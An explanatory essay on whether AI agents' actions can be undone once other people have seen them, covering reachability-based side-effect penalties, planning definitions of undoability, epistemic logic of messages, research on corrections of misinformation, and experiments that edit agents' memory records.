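# Reversibility of AI agents' actions when other people observe and react

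## What "reversible" means for one agent in a world it can see

In research on safe artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that chooses actions one after another in pursuit of a goal. An action is reversible if the agent can afterwards return the world to its state before the action. Researchers care about this because agents make mistakes, and it matters a great deal whether those mistakes can be undone. The idea developed in two fields. Automated planning computes sequences of actions that lead from a given situation to a goal, and researchers there use reversibility mainly to keep programs out of dead ends. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward, and researchers have used reversibility to discourage side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not require. Both fields developed their definitions mostly on small simulated worlds with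 a single agent.

A hypothetical example applies those definitions outside the simulated world. A supplier uses an AI agent to handle its correspondence. The agent mistakenly emails three customers to say that the supplier will drop them, and marks their accounts as closing in the customer database. An hour later it finds the error, withdraws the emails from the three mailboxes and restores the database. Customers read half of such emails within an hour, but by the standard definitions the agent has completely undone its action.

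### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning usually describes a world as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(z \mid x, a)$ of reaching state $z$ after taking action $a$ in state $x$, and a reward for each action in each state. A state is a full description of everything the model includes at one moment. At every step, the agent observes the current state, picks an action and moves to the next state. It picks actions using a policy, which assigns each state either an action or a set of probabilities over actions.

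"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the world reached that state. The model's builder therefore has to include in the state everything about the past that affects the future. In chess, for instance, the positions of the pieces are not enough, because a player may castle only if the king has not moved, and the positions don't show that. The mathematics includes no check for such omissions.

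The smallest sensible model of the email example has four yes-or-no facts: whether the message is in each of the three mailboxes, and whether the database marks the accounts as closing. That makes sixteen states. The agent can send the email, withdraw it, restore the database or wait, and we assume each action always works. Before the mistake, all four facts are "no". Sending the email changes them all to "yes". Withdrawing it changes the three mailbox facts back to "no", and restoring the database does the same for the fourth.

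### How surely and how quickly the agent can get back

The measure that most later work builds on comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind that they revised in 2019. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

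Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor above 0 and at most 1. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in the world, and the maximum means that the agent uses the best policy for reaching $y$. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state two steps away has reachability 0.98 and a state a hundred steps away has 0.37. A state the agent can never reach has reachability 0.

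Setting $\gamma_r$ to 1 removes the discount, and the formula then reduces to

$$R_1(x;y) = \max_{\pi} P\big(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty\big)$$

which is the best achievable probability of ever getting to $y$, however long it takes. Krakovna and colleagues prove that discounted reachability approaches this value as $\gamma_r$ approaches 1. The reason is fairly simple. On any journey that ends, $\gamma_r^N$ creeps up to 1, while a journey that never ends contributes nothing at any discount.

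Undiscounted and discounted reachability differ when recovery depends on chance or takes time. Suppose that withdrawing an email works only half of the time, but the agent can keep trying. Undiscounted reachability is then 1, because an attempt will eventually succeed. With a discount factor of 0.99, discounted reachability is about 0.98, because each attempt uses up a step. If the agent gets only one attempt, undiscounted reachability drops to 0.5.

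One can compute all this backwards from the target. The rule is that $R(y;y) = 1$, and that for any other starting point

$$R(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y)$$

The condition $R(y;y) = 1$ matters a lot in the email case because it means that an agent in $y$ has reached $y$, whatever it did earlier.

### The same test in planning

*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) defines when an action can be undone in STRIPS, a simple planning language in which a state is the set of facts that are true at that moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and makes some facts true and others false. An action that takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$ is undoable in $s$, meaning that it can be undone, if some sequence of further actions leads from $s'$ back to exactly $s$. Daum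 and colleagues call an action undoable, without specifying a state, if this holds in every state that the agent can reach from its starting point and in which it can take the action. They call the action universally undoable if this also holds in states that the agent could never reach.

Undoing an action may take several actions. In ZenoTravel, a standard test problem about aircraft and fuel, no single action reverses a flight, since flying back burns more fuel. The flight is still undoable, because refuelling, flying back and refuelling again restores the earlier state. Daum and colleagues also show that an agent can return to its starting state from any state it can reach if and only if all its actions are undoable. If they are, the agent can get back to the start by undoing its steps one at a time. Conversely, an agent that can always return to the start can undo an action taken in state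 $s$ by going back to the start and replaying the route that led to $s$.

In a world without chance, this is the same test as undiscounted reachability. An action that leads from $s$ to $s'$ is undoable in $s$ exactly when $R_1(s';s) = 1$, because a sequence of actions that leads back is a policy that arrives in finitely many steps. When actions can have several outcomes, planners have to specify how certain the return must be. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, use an existing distinction between weak reversal, where every outcome leaves some possible path back, and strong reversal, where a policy is certain to get back eventually. Their planning model has no probabilities, but if we assign positive probabilities to the outcomes, weak reversal corresponds to $R_1 > 0$ after every outcome and strong reversal to $R_1 = 1$.

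Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, define a stricter condition than Daum and colleagues do. Their "uniform reversibility" requires one fixed plan that undoes the action no matter which state the agent took it in. The supplier's agent has no such plan if it sometimes writes to customers whose accounts were already closing, because restoring the database to "open" would be wrong for those accounts. Morak and colleagues also prove that checking reversibility, with no limit on the length of the plan, is at least as hard as planning itself. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, encode uniform reversibility in logic programs that search for the fixed plan. All of these variants require the plan to restore every fact of the original state.

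### Charging the agent for what it puts out of reach

Reachability by itself changes nothing about how an agent behaves. To make it count, Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step. They compare the current state $s_t$ with a baseline $s'_t$, the state against which one judges what the agent has changed. In a world that stands still, the baseline can simply be the state before the agent acted. The simplest penalty is unreachability:

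$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

The penalty is 0 if the agent can certainly get back and 1 if it cannot get back at all. Without discounting, it penalizes only steps that the agent cannot be certain of reversing. Discounting adds a small penalty for reversible steps, because returning takes time. A scaling factor $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the task reward.

They prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition because some tasks require irreversible actions. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however much somebody wanted it. Under a penalty, the agent can still make the omelette if the reward is large enough.

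The trouble with unreachability is that it is all or nothing. Once the agent has done one irreversible thing the penalty sits at its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which takes in every state in the model and not only the baseline:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\, R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\big)$$

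Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are all the states in the model. Each state contributes the amount by which it is less reachable from the agent's current state than from the baseline, or zero if it is equally or more reachable from the current state. The penalty is the average of these contributions.

Suppose an agent pushes a crate in a world with ten states, all reachable from the baseline, with no discounting. If the push leaves nine states reachable, the agent has lost one state in ten and the penalty is 0.1. If the push wedges the crate and leaves only four reachable, the agent has lost six and the penalty is 0.6. If the starting state is the one lost in the first case and one of the six lost in the second, plain unreachability is 1 in both cases.

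Krakovna and colleagues do a similar calculation with two vases, which have four possible states, one for each combination of broken and intact. If both are intact, breaking one makes two of the four states unreachable (both intact, and only the other one broken), so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking both leaves only the state with both broken, so the penalty is 3/4. These averages weight every state equally, although people care about some states more than others. Krakovna and colleagues mention unequal weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, as future work.

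### The box in the corner

The difference between the two penalties showed up in an experiment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had introduced a set of small grid worlds, each at most ten by ten cells and meant to isolate one safety problem. In one of them, later known as Box, a box blocks the direct way to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. The shortest route requires pushing the box down, which leaves it stuck in a corner. The agent can instead push the box to the right and walk slightly further, and it could then still move the box back. A score hidden from the agent takes off 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall.

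The unreachability penalty does not favour pushing the box right, even though the agent can push it back, because the agent then ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one, which leaves the box in the corner. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes each and averaged the results over 20 random seeds, on a scale where 0 stands for the box in the corner and 1 for the safe detour. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline they tried, and no value of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 raised the score. Relative reachability scored close to 1, since a box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else.

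This is good evidence that exact return is too strict a test even with nobody else around. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives a starker case, a warehouse puzzle in which coins vanish when the agent collects them, so it cannot finish the task without irreversible steps. The success of relative reachability is harder to generalize, because Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of states, which they say is not tractable outside gridworlds.

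Newer systems still fail Box, though for a different reason. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested two language models on it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. When they had only the task, or only the visible reward to reflect on, both mostly pushed the box towards the corner, which saves two steps. When they also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous move, they typically settled on the detour within one or two rounds of three attempts each. But the warnings came from the hidden score. Someone had already decided that a box in a corner should be avoided, so the experiment does not test whether a model could work that out from reachability.

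### The formula applied to the email

In the sixteen-state model, just after sending the emails, the agent can return to its starting state in two steps that are certain to succeed. Without discounting, $R_1 = 1$ and the unreachability penalty is zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is about 0.02. An hour later, with the emails withdrawn and the database restored, the state is identical to the baseline, so the penalty is zero because $R(y;y) = 1$.

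Relative reachability does not help here as it did with the box. If the agent can certainly return to the earlier state, it can still reach anything it could have reached from there by going back first, so without discounting this penalty is also zero. With discounting, it is at most 0.02, compared with roughly 0.5 for breaking one of two vases.

People who design safeguards for working agents would not accept that answer. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites relative reachability as a forerunner of its own scheme, which sorts software agents' actions into five classes. Exact restoration, a return to the earlier state with nothing left over, has three requirements in this scheme. The earlier state must be fully recorded, the agent must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An email to three customers fails the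 third requirement once it is delivered, and it goes into the most severe class even if the agent can delete it afterwards. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores the reversibility of an agent's actions from 0 to 1 and gives 0 to any action that its hand-written rules list as having an external side effect.

In both schemes, people wrote the categories by hand with the outside world in mind, and neither scheme derives its answer from $R(x;y)$. The formula's arithmetic is correct, and zero is the right penalty for a world that consists of three mailboxes and a database. That world can stand in for the real one only if five things are true.

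1. Nobody else chooses. The maximum in $R(x;y)$ runs over the agent's own policies. Whatever other people do has to go into the transition probabilities, as though people were weather. Krakovna and colleagues point out that methods which protect the starting state work where the agent is the only source of change, and Leike and colleagues left multi-agent problems out of their suite because they found them harder to specify as gridworlds. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call reachability measures "indexical": what counts is which states this one agent can still bring about. A customer who can no longer get back to where they were does not enter the sum.

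2. The state holds everything that matters. Reachability compares descriptions, and two situations with the same description count as one. A customer who has read the email and a customer who has not are the same customer in a model that records only what is in the mailbox.

3. The agent sees the state. A policy picks an action for each state, so an agent can follow it only if it knows which state it is in. In Box the agent reads the position of the box off the grid. The supplier's agent can check that the mailboxes no longer hold the message. It may have no way to find out whether anyone opened the message before it disappeared.

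4. The time taken does not matter. Undiscounted reachability is the same for a withdrawal after one minute, one hour or one month, although customers read half of these emails within the first hour. Discounting repairs this only in part, because it charges for each step at a fixed rate, whatever happens in the world meanwhile. It also ignores other costs of the return trip, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. Canonaco and colleagues make the point with a shopping agent that places an order and then wants to be back where it was, with the item in the cart. If the order has not shipped, the agent can cancel, search for the item and add it again at a cost of 3. If the order has shipped, a return makes that 12. And because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it, the worst case has no upper limit, even though the agent is sure to succeed eventually.

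5. A return to the same state leaves no trace. An agent that left $y$ and came back scores exactly like one that never moved. This follows from the Markov restriction: if the past still made a difference, it would have to appear in the state, and then the agent would not be back in the same state.

The second and fifth assumptions are in tension. Daum and colleagues mention a planning problem in which rewinding a film cannot be undone, because it makes the fact "movie rewound" true and no available action makes it false again. Likewise, no action can make "this customer has read the message" false once it is true. If the model of the email includes this fact, the undiscounted unreachability penalty rises from 0 to 1 as soon as one of the three customers opens the message, even though the agent withdraws the same emails and restores the same database as before.

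## What a sent message does to its readers, and what a correction restores

Adding to the state whether each customer has read the email is enough to make a reversible action count as irreversible. But this fact doesn't distinguish a customer who believed the email from one who took it for a fraud, and it doesn't change when the customer reads a correction. Working out what a correction can restore requires a state that includes what customers know and believe. Researchers call an unrequested change in someone's knowledge or beliefs an epistemic side effect, and some have tried to measure such effects in simulated kitchens.

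### Knowledge as a list of possible worlds

Logicians describe what someone knows by listing the possible worlds, which are all the ways the world could be as far as that person can tell. The person knows a statement if it is true in every world on the list, so knowing more means having a shorter list. The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) applies this to groups of people and to networks of computers. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 2000) describes communication as transforming a system's state of knowledge, and in that sense sending an email changes the world much as pushing a box does.

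In this example, the three customers are A, B and C, and the mistake happens on a Monday. Beforehand, A doesn't know whether supply will end this year, whether the supplier will send a notice on Monday saying it will, or whether the supplier will send a retraction later that day. These three yes-or-no questions give eight possible worlds. On reading the notice, A rules out the four worlds in which the supplier sends none. On reading the retraction, A rules out two of the remaining four. The last two differ only in whether supply will end, so A is as unsure about that as before, even though A has ruled out six of the eight worlds.

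Dynamic epistemic logic is the study of how such lists change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) begins with the simplest case, a public announcement of a statement $F$, which removes every world in which $F$ is false:

$$W[F!] = \{\, v \in W : M, v \models F \,\}$$

Here $W$ is the set of worlds in the model $M$, and $M, v \models F$ means that $F$ is true at world $v$. Each announcement leaves a subset of the previous worlds, so no later announcement can restore a removed world. Two announcements in a row have the same effect as some single announcement. The notice and the retraction together amount to one message reporting that the supplier gave notice and then withdrew it, which is different from sending no message.

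This logic assumes that announcements are true and that everybody accepts them. The notice was false, so in the example A learns only that the supplier sent a notice, not that supply will end. If A had accepted the notice's content, A would have ruled out the real world, and a truthful retraction would have left no possible worlds. Logicians handle such cases by separating knowledge from belief. Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, explains that one can believe something false but not know it. Fabiano also observes that the formal languages available at the time for planning with other people's beliefs could not deal comprehensively with trust, dishonesty or deception, and a mistaken email raises at least the question of trust.

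### Readers who never forget

Nothing so far stops A from forgetting about the notice. The assumption that rules this out is perfect recall. In the framework of Fagin and colleagues, each agent has a local state, which contains all the information the agent has at that moment. An agent's local-state sequence is the list of local states it has gone through, leaving out immediate repetitions. Agent $i$ has perfect recall if, for any moment $m$ in a course of events $r$ and any moment $m'$ in a course of events $r'$,

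$$(r,m) \sim_i (r',m') \;\Rightarrow\; i \text{ has the same local-state sequence at both}$$

where $\sim_i$ means that $i$ has the same local state at the two moments. Put more simply, the agent's present local state fixes its whole history.

An agent with perfect recall can therefore never return to a local state it has left. Suppose A starts in local state $s$, moves to $s'$ on reading the notice, and returns to $s$ after a retraction. A's local-state sequence is $(s)$ before the notice and $(s, s', s)$ after the retraction. A would then have the same local state at two moments with different histories, which the definition forbids. So if the state of the world includes A's local state, the supplier's agent has no policy that leads back to the state before the notice. Undiscounted reachability is 0 and the unreachability penalty is 1.

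*Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, by Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, gives an equivalent description of perfect recall, in which an agent that has ruled out a course of events can never again consider it possible. A can therefore never again consider it possible that Monday passed without a notice.

Some of A's knowledge does not persist, however. On Monday A knows that it is Monday, but by Tuesday A no longer knows this. On Sunday A may also know that A has no idea whether a notice is coming, and A loses that knowledge on reading the notice. Fagin and colleagues show that knowledge persists when it concerns stable facts, which remain true once they are true. "The supplier sent a notice on Monday" is a stable fact. The supplier would like to restore "A has not heard about the notice", which is not stable.

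### The argument, and what forgetting and disbelief do to it

The case against undoing a message now takes four lines.

1. A customer who reads the notice learns that the supplier sent it.
2. A customer with perfect recall keeps that knowledge.
3. Any later message adds to what the customer knows and removes nothing.
4. So no later message returns the customer to the state before the notice.

I think the logic is sound, but it applies to more messages than a designer of safe agents would want. A thank-you note is irreversible for the same reason as a false or harmful notice. Relative reachability has the same problem. If the model represents "has read it" as a fact like "the vase is broken", the penalty is 1/2 for one reader, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three, whether they have read a false notice or a thank-you note. An agent under a heavy penalty of this sort would learn not to write to anyone.

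Some customers will not believe the notice. A might think it is a fraud and keep expecting deliveries. This limits the damage, but A still knows that the message arrived, so the first line of the argument holds.

It fails only for a customer who never opens the email, and for that customer a retraction can make things worse. Logicians call statements like "it is raining, but you don't know it" Moore sentences, and telling them to the person concerned makes them false. "We sent you a notice by mistake, and you don't know about it" is another. If B has not opened the notice, quietly deleting it might leave B's beliefs unchanged, whereas B would learn about the notice from an apology.

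Forgetting is a more serious objection to perfect recall. Fagin and colleagues themselves call the assumption typically unreasonable over long periods, because the agent needs a separate local state for every history it could have had. If all three customers are sure to forget the whole episode eventually, the supplier's agent can get back to the earlier state by waiting, and undiscounted reachability returns to 1. This result is strange, since it means almost any message can be undone by waiting long enough. Discounting helps, because with a discount factor of 0.99 per day and a year for the customers to forget, reachability is about 0.03.

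But a message does not cause its reader to forget, so forgetting does not change the conclusion about messages. Forgetting is also not selective, so a customer may forget the retraction and remember the notice. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) treats the effect of a correction as dependent on time, and reports an experiment in which simple reminders made it last longer.

The remaining premise is that later messages remove nothing. In the everyday sense, a retraction does remove something, because A becomes less sure that supply will end. In the possible-worlds description, the retraction adds a fact (the supplier withdrew the notice), and A's confidence shifts between the worlds A hasn't ruled out. So the premise is true of what A has ruled out, but it doesn't cover how likely A finds the rest. A practical person will reply that only the likelihood matters, and that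 A's memory of an email makes no difference if A once again expects deliveries to continue.

### When only the belief about supply matters

Suppose A initially thinks there is a 5% chance that supply will end, which is odds of 1 to 19. The notice is 19 times as likely if supply will end as if it will continue. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio makes them even, so A's belief rises to 50%. If the retraction is 19 times as likely when supply will continue, it divides the odds by 19 and returns A's belief to exactly 5%.

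The same two emails are also evidence about the supplier. Suppose A was 90% confident that the supplier is a reliable sender. A reliable sender contradicts itself like this with probability 0.02, an unreliable one with probability 0.2. After the retraction, A's confidence is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.018}{0.038} \approx 0.47$$

A's trust in the sender has fallen from 90% to 47%, while A's belief about supply has returned to where it began. For simplicity, this example calculates the two separately. In a joint calculation, A's doubts about the sender would also change how much weight A gives each of the two emails.

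Because A now trusts the supplier less, the supplier's next email will change A's beliefs less. Suppose a reliable supplier always sends a notice when supply will end and never sends one otherwise, while an unreliable supplier sends one half the time, whether or not supply will end. At 90% trust, a notice is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely if supply will end as if it won't, which is the ratio used above. At 47% trust, the ratio is only 2.8. If the supplier later sends A a genuine notice, A's belief that supply will end will rise from 5% to 13%, whereas before the mistake it would have risen to 50%.

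Two customers can therefore hold the same belief about supply and react very differently to the same email. A state that includes only the belief about supply leaves out something that affects the future, so it is not Markov. The practical person can answer by adding trust to the list of things to restore, and in this model the supplier's agent can restore it. Every later exchange without a contradiction multiplies the odds of reliability by 0.98/0.8, or about 1.2, and twelve such exchanges bring A's trust back above 90%. (Without the mistake, the same twelve exchanges would have brought it to 99%.) If A's belief about supply and trust in the agent determine everything A does, the agent has restored all that matters for the future, even though A remembers the incident.

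The dispute is about whether a few numbers can represent a reader's memory. They might for a customer who only places orders. But a customer who remembers the notice can also mention it to a colleague or raise it when the contract is due for renewal, whatever they now believe about supply. A retraction that restores the customer's earlier belief but leaves the memory is therefore compensation rather than exact restoration.

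### What the customers know about each other

Customers also have beliefs about other customers. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with traffic lights. It is not enough for a driver's peace of mind that every driver knows red means stop. She also has to know that the others know it, since otherwise one of them might, for all she knows, drive through a red light. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. With $E\varphi$ for "everyone knows $\varphi$", this is

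$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge EE\varphi \wedge EEE\varphi \wedge \dots$$

Knowledge of what others know can affect what people do even when their knowledge of the facts does not change. In the puzzle of the muddy children, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see. He then asks whether either knows that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no, but when he asks again, both answer yes. Each has reasoned that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and would have answered yes the first time. Without the announcement they could not have reasoned this way, because neither knew that the other knew there was a muddy child.

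Now suppose the supplier's agent sent three separate notices, so that A, B and C each think they are the only customer about to be dropped. In dynamic epistemic logic, each notice is a private announcement, which leaves everyone but its recipient believing that nothing has happened. An hour later the agent sends one apology with all three addresses visible. Each customer's belief about their own supply goes back to 5%, but the correction has also created new knowledge. Each customer now knows that the supplier made the same mistake with the other two, and that the other two can see this as well.

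Three separate apologies would avoid this, at least until the customers talk to one another. But if A learns that B received a notice and does not know whether B also received a retraction, A may suppose that B is still looking for another supplier. That gives A a reason to behave differently, even though every customer's belief about their own supply is back to normal.

Strictly, even the joint apology does not make anything common knowledge, because A cannot be sure that B has opened it. A theorem about common knowledge in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers announcements that everybody accepts and that everybody knows everybody has heard, as in a meeting with all three customers present. To describe the state fully, the model would have to include what A knows, what A thinks B knows, what A thinks B thinks A knows, and so on without end. Fabiano reports that most search-based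 planning programs of this type limit the depth of this nesting. Such a limit also restricts which differences between "before" and "after" the program can detect.

### How well corrections work on people

In the numerical example, the retraction was exactly strong enough to cancel the notice. Psychologists have run many experiments to test whether real retractions are that strong. In the usual task, which Johnson and Seifert made well known in 1994, participants read a made-up news report containing a claim that is later withdrawn. In one common version, a waterworks shuts down because of dead fish. Participants first read that a company had dumped toxic chemicals in the water, and then that there was no evidence against the company. Afterwards they typically still agree to some degree with the original claim and with inferences from it, such as that the company should take responsibility.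 This is called the continued influence effect. Giving participants another explanation for the event weakens the effect but often does not eliminate it.

One theory is that people build a mental model of an event as they read and then revise it incompletely. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested this in *The continued influence effect and situation models* with 435 participants, who read the waterworks story with the claim and the retraction attributed either to credible journalists or to bloggers of low credibility. When participants learned about the source just before each statement, credible sources made both the claim and the retraction more influential. The participants' mental models, which the researchers measured along the way, largely accounted for this effect. Participants who learned about the sources only after reading showed no such effect. In the supplier's case, the same sender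 wrote both emails, so the credibility that helps the retraction also made the original notice more influential.

On average, the effect that remains after a correction is small. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not entirely remove the effect of misinformation (r = −0.05, p = 0.045). That correlation accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's answers, and the p-value only just passes the usual threshold. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's view of the world and came from the source of the misinformation itself. They worked worse when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when the correction was late. By these criteria the supplier's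 position is fairly good, because it made the error only once and is correcting it itself after an hour. Its main disadvantage is that customers had reason to trust it.

A recent dispute concerns a distinction that matters for reversibility. A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín on misinformation about science had reported an average effect close to zero ($d = 0.11$, where $d$ is a difference measured in standard deviations). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average mixed two kinds of comparison:

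- people who have seen a correction against people who have seen only the misinformation, which measures how far the correction moves them;
- people who have seen both against people who have seen neither, or the same people before and after, which measures how much of the misinformation remains.

The blog Data Colada compared this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five the dieter still wanted to lose, and wrongly concluding that the diet had no effect. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their method, saying they had wanted to know whether corrections outweigh the remaining effect of the misinformation. They estimated the effect of corrections alone at $d = 0.39$ (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50).

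The comparison with people who never saw the misinformation is the relevant one for judging whether an action can be undone, because it measures against the earlier state. An effect of 0.39 does not show whether anyone returned to that state, since that also depends on how far the misinformation had moved them. Only 28% of the experiments in the collection made both comparisons. Chan and Albarracin also found signs of publication bias in both. Studies in which corrections did little seemed to be missing, as did studies in which little misinformation persisted. If so, the published record exaggerates both how well corrections work and how much misinformation remains after them.

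In some newer experiments, corrections came close to fully undoing the effect of the original message. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two preregistered experiments on false claims about cancer, with 1,046 participants, one of them with a two-week delay before the final test. Both correction formats were highly effective. *Did he or didn’t he?* examined impressions of a person, which are perhaps closer to what a customer forms of a supplier. Participants in three experiments read 27 statements about a man called John. In one condition, these included something discreditable, such as an affair with his best friend's wife, and a later retraction of it. The evidence that the retracted claim had a lasting effect on their impressions of him was mixed.

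Nearly all of this evidence concerns belief in a claim or opinions of the person it is about, rather than trust in whoever made the claim. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* measured trust in the original claimant and in the corrector separately from belief. It found that the corrector's expertise and integrity increased belief in the correction and trust in the corrector. That helps a supplier correcting its own mistake only if its customers still credit it with those qualities afterward. The participants in these studies were also mostly reading about strangers, with nothing at stake. Customers whose production depends on a delivery might check more carefully, or might order elsewhere before they see the correction.

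A judge who rules evidence inadmissible tells the jurors to disregard it, usually without suggesting that it is false. This is harder than changing a belief, because jurors who have heard about a confession, for example, must act as if they hadn't. Psychologists who study mock juries have generally found that the instruction does not reliably remove the evidence's effect on verdicts.

### Recipients whose memory someone can edit

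Customers increasingly use their own software agents to read their mail. An agent built on a language model keeps much of its memory as a text record of its instructions, past actions, received messages and results. Someone with access can delete the notice from that record. The agent then no longer has perfect recall, and the argument about messages is no longer conclusive, because deleting text is not sending a message.

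Researchers can restore an agent's records and data very exactly, which nobody can do with a human customer. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, a Salesforce paper, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) saved agents' records mid-task together with the data the agents were working on, then loaded these saved states and ran a fixed script of actions. Five restored copies and the uninterrupted original ended in the same final state in all 200 cases on one benchmark and in all 20 on another.

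The researchers' main experiments test what happens when the record no longer matches the world. In the benchmark AgentCE-Bench, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right value for each square. The researchers took 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value, changed the record but not the grid, and let one of two models, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, continue from there. They scored each run by the share of the next few unfinished squares that held the right value at the end. There were normally three of these squares, usually including the wrong one.

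With the record unedited, the models got 50% of these squares right, and adding a note with no useful content made no clear difference. Adding a truthful note identifying the mistake and giving the right value raised the score to 66%. When the researchers instead rewrote the agent's past action so that it seemed to have entered the right value in the first place, the score fell to 44%, even though the model could read the right value in the record.

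A further experiment also varied the actual state of the database in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed the database, then kept or removed the change and, independently, set the agent's receipt to report success or failure. The table gives the share of whole tasks the agents went on to complete, with results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 combined.

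| | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Receipt reports failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the receipt was true, whether or not the change was in place. The researchers tested six more models, for a total of eight. In seven of the eight, a success receipt helped more when the change was actually in place, at the 95% level, and in six this held at the stricter 97.5% level that the researchers had set for their main result. False receipts also led to duplicated work. In tasks where the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs when the receipt wrongly reported failure, compared with 4% when it correctly reported success.

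Suppose C's purchasing agent has read the notice and ordered replacement parts from another company. Deleting the notice from the agent's record leaves the order in place but removes the explanation for it. The experiments suggest that a truthful note, saying that the notice was a mistake and that the order was a response to it, would serve C better than the deletion. The evidence is indirect, because Pakhomov and colleagues edited records of what agents had done, not messages that agents had received. They also rewrote an action, which put a false statement into the record, rather than only removing a true one.

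It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from truthfulness. The truthful note gave the model the right answer, came in the user's voice and implied that work remained, while the rewritten action implied that none did. In a separate round of tests, a note with only the right value gained 12 points over the unedited record, compared with 16 for the full note. In the main experiment, about three quarters of the truthful note's gain was at the square it named. The finding that a tidied record can do harm while the error remains in the world is fairly secure, at least for these tasks, but the reason for it is still uncertain.

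None of the experiments tests the case closest to exact restoration, in which someone deletes the notice and reverses everything the agent did because of it. A program whose behaviour depends only on its record and its surroundings would then behave as if the notice had never come, apart from the randomness in its answers, so this case hardly needs an experiment. Such a restoration is hard to carry out because the three records belong to the customers, and the supplier's agent has no permission to write in them. By the time anyone deletes the notice, a purchasing agent may have passed a summary of it to another program, or to a purchasing manager, who will remember it.

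## Why an agent often cannot tell whether an action has been undone

Suppose customer B was travelling all Monday and never opened the notice. When the supplier's agent withdraws it an hour later, B knows and expects exactly what B would have known and expected without it. The agent has achieved exact restoration for B, but it cannot find that out. It sees only that B has not replied, and it would see the same if B had read the notice, believed it and started looking for another supplier.

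### Restored, restorable and known to be restored

An agent may be able to restore an earlier state, and may even restore it, without knowing that it has. Suppose an agent sets a thermostat dial with ten positions to position 1 without noting where it stood before. In one sense the agent could restore the earlier state, because one turn of the dial would reach the old position, whatever it was. If the agent guesses 6 and the dial did stand at 6, the earlier state is back. But the agent doesn't know this, because a wrong guess would have looked the same.

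This agent can fully observe the current state and is missing only a fact about the past. *On Reversing Actions* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2007) identifies this as the difference between undoing and ordinary planning. A planner normally knows its goal, but an agent trying to undo an action generally doesn't know which state it must return to.

The agent is usually also unsure about the present, because it sees only part of the state. This condition is called partial observability. After each action the agent receives an observation, such as a success message, but several different states may produce the same observation. The agent's belief state is the set of states that fit everything it has observed. Its policy therefore has to map histories of observations, instead of states, to actions.

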